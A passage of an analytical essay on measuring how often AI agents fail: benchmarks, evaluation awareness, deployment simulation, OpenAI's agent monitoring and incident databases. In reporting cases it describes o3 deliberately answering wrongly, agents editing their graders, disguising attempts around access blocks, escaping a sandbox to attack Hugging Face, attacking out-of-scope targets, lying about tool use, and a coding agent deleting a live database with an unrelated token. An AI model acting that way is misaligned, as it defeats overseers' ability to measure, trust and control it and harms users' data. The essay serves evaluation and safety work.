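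A better test of the benchmarks would be whether two that measure the same risk agree. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure the same risk, and InjecAgent results can't be used to rank the models, because ten of the 11 had a failure rate of zero. The top models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed every AgentDojo test and passed every InjecAgent test. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, but that is hard to reconcile with the same models' perfect results on InjecAgent.

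Another possible explanation is that the AgentDojo scores are reversed, with successful defenses counted as successful attacks. Li and colleagues found that the ranking was consistent across most of AgentDojo's settings, but reversed scores would be just as consistent. The main conclusion depends on whether the scores are reversed, because flipping the AgentDojo column raises W to about 0.56, which would make it statistically significant. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but somebody would have to read what the agents did to rule it out.

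### Scoring errors and the case for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should always analyze an agent's logs. A log records the agent's instructions, actions and any reasoning it wrote down, whereas most benchmarks report only whether the agent passed. The researchers collected cases in which the logs changed how a score should be interpreted.

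Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers online, copied a fix from the project's later history or edited the code that graded them. Other errors made scores too low. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and an overly strict grader in another benchmark underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. In τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of airline customer service, errors and ambiguities in the tasks nearly halved the measured rate at which leading agents succeeded on all five attempts.

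These are mostly errors in measuring capability, but pass/fail scores can also hide harm. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They also point out that a coding agent that fails because of a typing mistake gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a branch of the code. The pass rate therefore doesn't show how often agents make destructive errors such as deletions.

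There are usually too many logs for people to read, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose the company runs its agent 10,000 times and the agent issues a destructive command in 10 of those runs. A judge that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs will flag 9 real cases and about 100 false ones. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

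A person can check 109 flagged runs in a day or two. Kirgis and colleagues use almost the same example, a search for database deletions by a coding agent. They advise the evaluator to focus on missing as few deletions as possible, because deletions are rare and easy to confirm by hand.

Government evaluators use similar methods. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model as a monitor to search full records of agents' reasoning and actions for cheating, and revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found, and also warns that it may have missed cases.

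*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by adding shortcuts to a benchmark of coding tasks, designed so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for these planted shortcuts, but an agent that cheated in another way could escape detection.

### When the model suspects a test

Accurate scoring doesn't help if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

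A model can mention the possibility of a test and then carry on as usual, so the figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. It can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so evaluators can't assume that the remaining 4% of cases are free of suspicion. Even if they were, there would be too few to rely on. In 1,000 runs there would be only 40 such cases, and 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9%.

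In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, although a model that suspects a test might be expected to behave better than usual.

One proposed explanation for the gap between test results and real use is that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. For example, an agent that sees a warning during a long coding task might conclude that the test measures persistence, and continue. In an experiment, telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite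 direction. This supports the claim that the stated purpose causes a change in behavior, but the evidence that wrong guesses explain the gap with real use is only correlational.

If this is right, a company can't correct a benchmark rate by adding a fixed margin for evaluation awareness, because the error could go in either direction. A model might also do badly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues describe a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalized for doing too well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring, adversarial audits and deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with a new model.

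### Extrapolating to rare failures

A benchmark with 1,000 tasks will often contain no example of a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to estimate the rate of such failures from a small sample.

A language model's outputs are partly random, so each task has its own probability of producing the failure. A task with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will nearly always look safe in a single run. If the failure is a specific output, a tester with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate the chance of that output directly. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate the chance of failure by running the same task many times.

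Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample and how they grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones and colleagues convert each task's failure probability *p* into a score,

s = −log(−log p)

and look at the highest scores. Near the top, the share of tasks that exceed a given score falls roughly exponentially, so the logarithm of that share against the score is close to a straight line. They fit the line to the highest scores in the sample and extend it to find the score that only one task in a much larger number should exceed.

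Suppose the company finds that the worst task in 100 typically has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On this scale, the line gives the following forecasts.

| Number of tasks | Failure probability of the worst task |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 49 |

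In a year of 120,000 sessions, the company should therefore expect at least one task about 20 times as dangerous as the worst one in its test.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of held-out queries. The method worked for sets up to about a thousand times the size of the sample, and most forecasts of the worst query's failure probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. This is impressive for events that the sample doesn't contain, but the error is still large for a company deciding how much to spend, because an expected 0.71 losses a year could be anything from 0.07 to 7.

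The method also assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as the real ones. A new type of customer database could produce failures that lie on a different line. Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for the worst input instead of sending a random one. If the model detects the test, its measured failure probabilities may be wrong, and any error will carry over when the line is extended.

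### Comparing versions and reaching rare situations

Benchmarks are most useful when the tester changes only the model, as in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. AISI gave the model cybersecurity tests and watched for attacks on targets outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

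This comparison would be hard to get from ordinary use, because few users put an agent in a position to attack anyone. It would also be dangerous, because agents can attack real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI avoided this risk by having language models simulate the whole environment. It also turned off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt. The rate in the test is therefore not a forecast for GPT-6 Astra with its filters on, but the increase from one model to the next is still concerning.

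The software company could use a benchmark in the same way before replacing the model behind its coding agent. Suppose it stages 1,000 risky migrations, and the old model issues a destructive command in 30 of them and the new model in 60. The 3% and 6% rates don't apply to normal sessions, but if the ratio of two holds there, the company can double the rate in its logs from 1 to 2 destructive commands per 1,000 sessions. With the same safeguards, expected permanent losses would rise from 0.71 to about 1.4 a year. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.3 to 3.1.

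The calculation also assumes that the new model's failures are no worse than the old one's, which may be wrong even if the rates are identical. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, because they may find more harmful methods that are harder to detect. The benchmark would count a deletion as one destructive command whether the model hid it from the reviewer or asked for approval, but a model that hid it would be much more dangerous for the company.

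## Rates measured in real use

The software company could avoid the problems of artificial tests by counting losses in its own 120,000 sessions a year. The tasks, permissions and safeguards would be the ones it cares about, and there would be no test for the agent to recognize. But the worst losses are rare, so the company will probably have none to count.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the coding agent runs for a year without permanently losing data. If each session independently has a probability *p* of causing a loss, the probability of *n* clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The upper limit of 3/n is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular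 complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

With 120,000 sessions, the 95% upper limit is 25 losses per million sessions, or three a year. A clean year therefore can't rule out a rate that would be disastrous for the company. To bring the limit down to 1 per million, the estimate from its original fault tree, the company would need 3 million clean sessions, which would take 25 years. (The Wilson interval used earlier for benchmarks gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.8/n, mainly because it splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit.)

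The agent would also have to stay the same for those 25 years. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, each model runs for only 40,000 sessions, and the limit for each is 75 per million. The company can pool the records only if it assumes that the replacements made no difference. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a similar assumption would have been wrong. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, but a new model trained for long tasks often kept trying to get around it. OpenAI had missed this behavior in its existing tests, and paused access to the model after seeing it in limited internal use.

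A year without a loss also barely distinguishes between the two versions of the company's fault tree. The probability of such a year is 0.89 if the safeguards fail independently (0.12 expected losses) and still 0.49 if one credential can defeat both (0.71). A company that initially thought the two versions equally likely would raise its probability for the independent version to 64%. After five such years, the odds would be about 19 to 1 in favor of that version. A security engineer could probably find out which version is right in an afternoon by checking whether the credential can delete the backups.

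The company's records are much more informative about common events. Its yearly count of about 120 destructive commands has a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 143. If a new model doubled the rate, the company would see about 20 commands a month instead of 10. At the old rate, a count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the company could notice the change within a month or so. A doubling of permanent losses could go unnoticed for many years.

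### From an upper limit to an estimate

The limit of three losses a year is a conservative figure, not the company's best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately conservative figures can backfire in later calculations, and advises analysts to be candid instead. For example, if the company used this limit to set its backup budget, it might neglect a more serious risk that it had estimated realistically.

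The alternative is to choose a prior (a probability distribution for the rate) before seeing the record, then use the record to revise it by Bayes' theorem. When the record contains no losses, the result depends heavily on the prior. Even priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions.

| Prior | Expected losses a year, after one clean year | Chance that the next year is clean |
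|---|---|---|
| Every rate is equally likely | 1.0 | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates | 0.5 | 71% |
| The two fault trees are equally likely | 0.33 | 75% |

The last row uses information the company already has about its permissions, reviewer and backups. The estimate of 0.33 could still be wrong, because the figures in the trees are uncertain and both trees may leave something out. But someone who disagrees can say which figure to change, whereas it's hard to argue usefully about which of the other two priors better represents ignorance.

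### Very low failure rates

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates required of software on which lives depend. If a flight-control system may fail only once in a billion hours, then by the rule of three, engineers would need to test it for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 copies continuously would still take 340 years.

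Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, but these models still require too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the system keeps working if one version fails. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions are assumed to fail independently, but Butler and Finelli found this assumption problematic. The company made a similar assumption when it multiplied the failure rates of its reviewer and its backups.

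Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also concluded, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A program may therefore be as safe as its makers say, even if nobody can prove it from the program's record. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

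The argument is weaker for a popular AI agent, because thousands of companies may use it at once. If 500 companies each ran 120,000 sessions a year, a year without a loss in those 60 million sessions would give an upper limit of 0.05 losses per million sessions. But that limit would be an average over companies with very different permissions and backups, so it could be much too low for a company that gives its agent a powerful credential.

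### Losses that nobody notices

The calculations so far assume that monitoring catches every loss. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). If it catches half, a year with no detected losses is compatible with up to 50 losses per million sessions, or six a year.

A company would quickly notice that its main customer database was gone. It might not notice the loss of an old archive until somebody needed it, perhaps long after the backups had expired. Other harms can be even harder to detect, such as an agent copying customer records to a place where too many people can read them.

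To estimate *d*, the company can stage failures and see how many its monitoring catches. If it stages 100 and catches 75, the 95% interval for *d* is about 66% to 82%. This estimate covers only the kinds of failure the company thought to stage. Real failures may be harder to spot, especially if the agent hides what it has done.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Normally a company can't count a new model's failures in real use until it has released the model. Deployment simulation is an attempt to forecast failure rates before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

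The researchers choose a random user message from recent conversations with the old model. They keep the conversation only up to that message and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model then grades the reply for each type of misbehavior. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the resulting rate with the forecast. They simulate only one reply per conversation because adding more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

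The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 types of misbehavior. These included forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and deception, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main results are therefore about chat and don't show how well the method would forecast an agent's failures.

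Replayed conversations have an advantage over benchmarks because they look real to the model. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all ordinary benchmark runs as tests.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.
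- They would be more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.
- No new type of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simulations were good at predicting the direction of large changes. The comparison covers only 13 cases, in which the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulations got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). In three of the prompts' six misses, neither model had produced any extremist content in the tests, so there was no difference from which to predict a direction.

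The predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs. A forecaster who knew only that common problems tend to stay common would also achieve a high correlation, because some types of misbehavior are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, made up facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave dangerous help with self-harm in about four. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

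The comparison between the simulation and reusing the old rates was just as close. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study didn't support the first hypothesis. The simulation's accuracy also varied across types.

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
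| Lying about the use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it hadn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Making up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was forecast to become much rarer but became about three times as common, making the forecast too low by a factor of 21. The forecast of a threefold increase in lying about tools was almost exactly right.

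To score a forecast *p* for a type of misbehavior that occurred in *K* of *N* replies, the researchers used the average negative log-likelihood,

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. In practice, common types of misbehavior influence the average most. Without the category for made-up facts, the simulation would have had a better average score than the old rates. The result therefore depends on that one category, but it would be unfair to drop a category after seeing that its forecast was wrong.

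Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat the old rates for 8 of those 11 types, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but this comparison favors the simulation, because using the old rates assumes no change, which must be wrong wherever the change was large. Developers also don't know before release which types will change that much.

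The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. After the release they improved the simulation, and they registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison. Each step changed the p-values. A low p-value is evidence that the simulation was better.

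| Version | Against the old rates | Against the challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Someone deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts, which didn't significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the challenging prompts shouldn't count as confirming their second hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

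OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which would be good enough for many decisions. A company that expected 10 destructive commands a month would plan in much the same way for 7 or 15. But it wouldn't know in advance whether its forecast's error was typical or like the one for calculator hacking.

### Where the errors came from

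A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from real use, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate)

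The first ratio on the right compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations. The second compares a simulation of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 in real use. If one ratio is 2 and the other is 0.5, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation rather than from the change in conversations. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from what serves real users, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging, but forecasts for later models are needed to show whether the large errors are gone.

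A single model's rates also varied over time. For a typical type of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of this variation. A model doesn't have one fixed failure rate, even with the same developer and broadly the same users. The researchers now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period.

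Deployment simulation can also reveal types of misbehavior that nobody was looking for. The only new type the researchers know of in these ChatGPT releases is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. A test they ran in hindsight showed that their automated audit would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, as the third hypothesis predicted. In about 700,000 conversations, a problem at the threshold rate would have appeared about 20 times. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit never misses a problem that appears at least 10 times.

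OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. The method therefore can't forecast the coding agent's permanent losses, which occur in between one and six sessions per million. Destructive commands are common enough to forecast, at 1 in 1,000 sessions. If the company replayed 20,000 old sessions, it would expect about 20 such commands at the current rate, and 40 would be a clear warning about the new model.

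Outsiders can't normally replay a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues instead tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The simulations still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that uses an agent has its own logs to replay, which puts it in a better position than an outside auditor.

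### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. The company could avoid this problem by letting the new model work on its live database, but the model might then cause the loss the company was trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues tried using a language model to simulate an agent's tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex and had GPT-5.5, then unreleased, redo the last part of each one while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, GPT-5.4 could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

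The researchers then gave another copy of GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. They also replayed sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and found misbehavior rates close to the actual ones. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

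These results show that an agent's tools can be simulated fairly realistically, but they don't test forecasting, because the study doesn't compare the forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after its release. A different judge might also tell real endings from simulated ones more easily than GPT-5.4 could.

The original session is also less helpful when the new model acts differently from the old one. Suppose the company's old agent always renamed tables, and the new one starts deleting and rebuilding them. The old logs contain no response to the deletion, so the tool simulator has to invent one. The simulation may therefore be least reliable for new kinds of destructive behavior. The company could reduce this problem by running the commands on a disposable copy of the database.

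### Monitoring agents at OpenAI

In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, published by OpenAI, Tarre (2026) reports that the company monitored tens of millions of sessions of its own coding agents over five months. A model based on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end. It gave any suspicious behavior a category and a severity level, and people reviewed the more serious cases.

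About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming.

Turning these numbers into rates requires assuming a number of sessions. A thousand alerts would be 100 per million sessions if there were 10 million sessions, or 20 per million if there were 50 million. For the highest level, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per million with 10 million sessions. The company in the example would need more than 80 years to record that many sessions.

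But the limit assumes that the monitor would have caught every such case, and OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many its monitor misses in real traffic. If the monitor catches one in ten, the limit is 3 per million. A scheming agent would have a reason to hide its scheming from the monitor, so the monitor could be least likely to catch the behavior that the highest level is meant to cover.

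Some evidence suggests that the monitor works. It flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others that people might have missed. The value of this check depends on the number of reports. Catching all of 10 reported cases would be compatible with missing up to 26% of similar cases, while catching all of 100 would be compatible with missing up to 3%. Employees are also likely to report the cases that are easiest to see, which may also be easy for the monitor to catch. In a separate test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage code, but OpenAI notes that this test was easier in several ways than monitoring real work.

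In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in unusual or local setups. Even 0.1% would be 10,000 sessions in every 10 million, and unusual setups may well be riskier than standard ones. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) later found gaps in the system as it stood in July. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company was using several layers of automated monitoring and testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

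### Why alerts aren't incidents

An alert means that a monitor flagged something as suspicious. To estimate an incident rate, the company would have to remove false alarms and alerts caused by its own tests, then allow for the incidents its monitor missed. Suppose it gets 200 alerts in a year, of which 80 come from tests. If half of the other 120 are false alarms, 60 are real. If the monitor catches three quarters of real cases, there were about 80 incidents altogether, or 670 per million sessions. The raw count of 200 alerts would be too high by a factor of 2.5. With fewer tests and a less sensitive monitor, the raw count could instead be too low.

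Even a real case may not involve any harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent received an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways around the restriction, including disguising what it was doing, before switching to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI changed the instructions that had encouraged the behavior, which made similar cases less frequent. Counting this case alongside a deleted database would still be misleading.

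OpenAI's highest severity level is also for signs of serious misalignment, not for the largest losses. An agent that deletes a customer database because it mistook it for a test copy can ruin a company without scheming. Another agent might plan elaborately to deceive its user but do no damage because it lacks the necessary permissions. A record with no alerts at the highest level is therefore weak evidence about how often agents cause expensive accidents.

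For its fault tree, the company would do better to count destructive commands, commands that got past the reviewer, and failed restores, because software can detect most of these from the database's logs without judging the agent's intentions. The language-model monitor would still be useful for finding behavior nobody had thought to count.

Tarre calls OpenAI's account a rare look at how a leading developer oversees its own agents. Other developers don't appear to have published comparable counts of alerts and sessions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six detailed reports of concerning behavior from the previous six months. These reports can help others recognize similar failures, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because the cases were selected.

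If another developer published its alerts per million sessions, a lower number wouldn't necessarily mean safer agents. Its monitor might miss more failures, its staff might run fewer tests, or it might count a long task as one session where OpenAI would count several. For a fair comparison, both developers would have to run their monitors on the same set of sessions, including some with known failures.

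## Public incident reports

Most companies that run AI agents don't publish the agents' failures or the number of sessions. Outsiders learn about failures mainly from news stories, lawsuits and posts by the people affected, and several public databases collect these reports. Analysts can use the databases to find failure paths they might not have thought of, but can't reliably estimate incident rates from them.

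### How cases get into a database

People submit published reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors sort them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a role. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They don't rule on whether the allegations are true. Ten articles about one event count as one incident, and a later lawsuit over it doesn't add another.

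The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused actual harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm), and unrelated events. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be grouped as a separate event, so the monitor can count a long-running story twice. The monitor switched to language models in November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling older cases, so a comparison across that date could partly reflect the change of method.

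### Harm, near misses, blocked attempts and allegations

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The databases differ most over events that stop short of harm. If the press reported the following events at the software company, the two databases would probably treat them like this:

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
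|---|---|---|
| The agent permanently deletes live data | Incident | Incident |
| An engineer happens to see a deletion starting and cuts the connection | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The permission check blocks a destructive command | Usually left out | Possibly a hazard |
| A customer sues, alleging that the agent deleted its records | Incident (alleged harm) | Depends on how the press describes it |

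Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event stopped by a built-in safeguard working as designed usually doesn't qualify. This rule makes sense for an archive of harm, but it excludes the 114 commands a year that the company's check stops, and the company needs to count those to estimate how well the check works.

Even with a definition, sorting the cases is hard. In an early sample of 100 classified incidents in the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. The share of near misses could therefore have been between 15% and 59%.

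### Why a count isn't a rate

To turn a database's count into an incident rate, an analyst needs two more numbers:

incident rate = cases in the database / (share of cases that reach it × exposure)

Suppose a database lists 12 permanent data losses caused by coding agents in a year. If 1 loss in 50 becomes public and the agents ran a billion sessions, the rate is 0.6 per million sessions. If only 1 in 500 becomes public and the agents ran 100 million sessions, the rate is 60 per million. The two versions of the company's fault tree give 1 and 5.9 losses per million, and both fall between these two rates.

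Aviation deaths can be expressed as a rate because passenger miles are recorded. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No similar record of use exists for AI agents, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without defensible exposure figures. They add that the database probably overrepresents prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language news, and that it often omits failures inside private organizations.

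### Comparing the growth of incidents and usage

If nobody knows the rate, it might still be possible to find out whether it is rising or falling. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried this for generative AI as a whole. The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in showing that AI is insurable. (The same work also reports that the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe.)

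The incident index averages four series: cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic on actions such as banning accounts and removing content. The usage index averages ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on access to models, which gets double weight. Each series is divided by its 2023 value before averaging.

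By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its first value. Leaving out one series at a time gives values from 11.2% (without ChatGPT's weekly users) to 30.9% (without the AI Incident Database).

Some of these figures don't fit the stated method. Removing one of four series can raise their average by at most a third, so the incident index without the AI Incident Database should be at most 5.0, but the published value is 5.94. The usage index without ChatGPT's weekly users is too high for the same reason. Several series have no data for 2023, and the appendix doesn't explain how the calculation handles these gaps.

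Comparisons between two series are easier to check. Cases in the database roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled, while business spending on models grew 25-fold. But most of the incidents involve consumers, so business spending is a poor measure of consumers' exposure.

Trout and colleagues list many biases themselves. Where they don't give a direction, the table shows the likely one.

| Bias | Effect on the measured fall in the ratio |
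|---|---|
| Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports | Too small |
| The press loses interest in failures as AI becomes routine | Too large |
| Developers invest more in detecting misuse, so they find more of it | Too small |
| Developers' figures include harm they prevented and duplicate notices | Too small, according to Trout and colleagues |
| Lawsuits reflect the legal market, mainly in the US | Unclear |
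| Spending figures ignore falling prices and companies' in-house models | Too small |
| User counts ignore how much each person uses AI | Too small, if use per person is rising |
| Reasoning models and AI in Google Search inflate the amount of text | Too large |
| More efficient models process less text for the same work | Too small |
| Businesses keep failures quiet to protect their reputations | Too large, if they hide a growing share |
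| Some early figures are missing or estimated | Unclear |

They suspect that the second bias heavily outweighs the first. The fourth is weaker than they suggest, because dividing each series by its 2023 value cancels out a constant bias. If half of all notices were duplicates every year, the index would be the same as with no duplicates.

The only comparison within a single provider gives a much less favorable result. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the first to the second fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. A steady fall to 19.6% over two years would have reached 44% after one, so the shorter period doesn't explain the difference. The figures can't show whether OpenAI became better at finding violations, as Trout and colleagues suggest, or whether the rate of violations per message hardly changed.

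Trout and colleagues claim only that usage is growing faster than incidents, because they have just three yearly data points and their index combines very different kinds of event. The claim is probably true, but the index still has nearly four times as many incidents as in 2023. A company with a coding agent also can't get an incident rate from this result, because it gives only a fifth of a rate that is itself unknown.

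### What one deletion can add to a model

A single well-documented case can be more useful to the company than the whole index. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion of April 2026 as Incident 1469, with three reports and a two-sentence summary. Two first-hand accounts give more of the failure path. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* before anyone had recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, the cloud provider.

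| What happened | Safeguard that failed or was missing |
|---|---|
| While working in a test environment, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume | Written rules against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested |
| It looked for an API token (a key that lets software act on an account) and found one in an unrelated file | Keeping credentials where the agent can't reach them |
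| The token, which Crane had created for managing web domains, also allowed deletions | Limits on what a token can do |
| Railway's system deleted the live volume at once | A 48-hour delay, which applied in Railway's dashboard but not to direct commands from software |
| The backups on the volume went too | Backups in a separate place |

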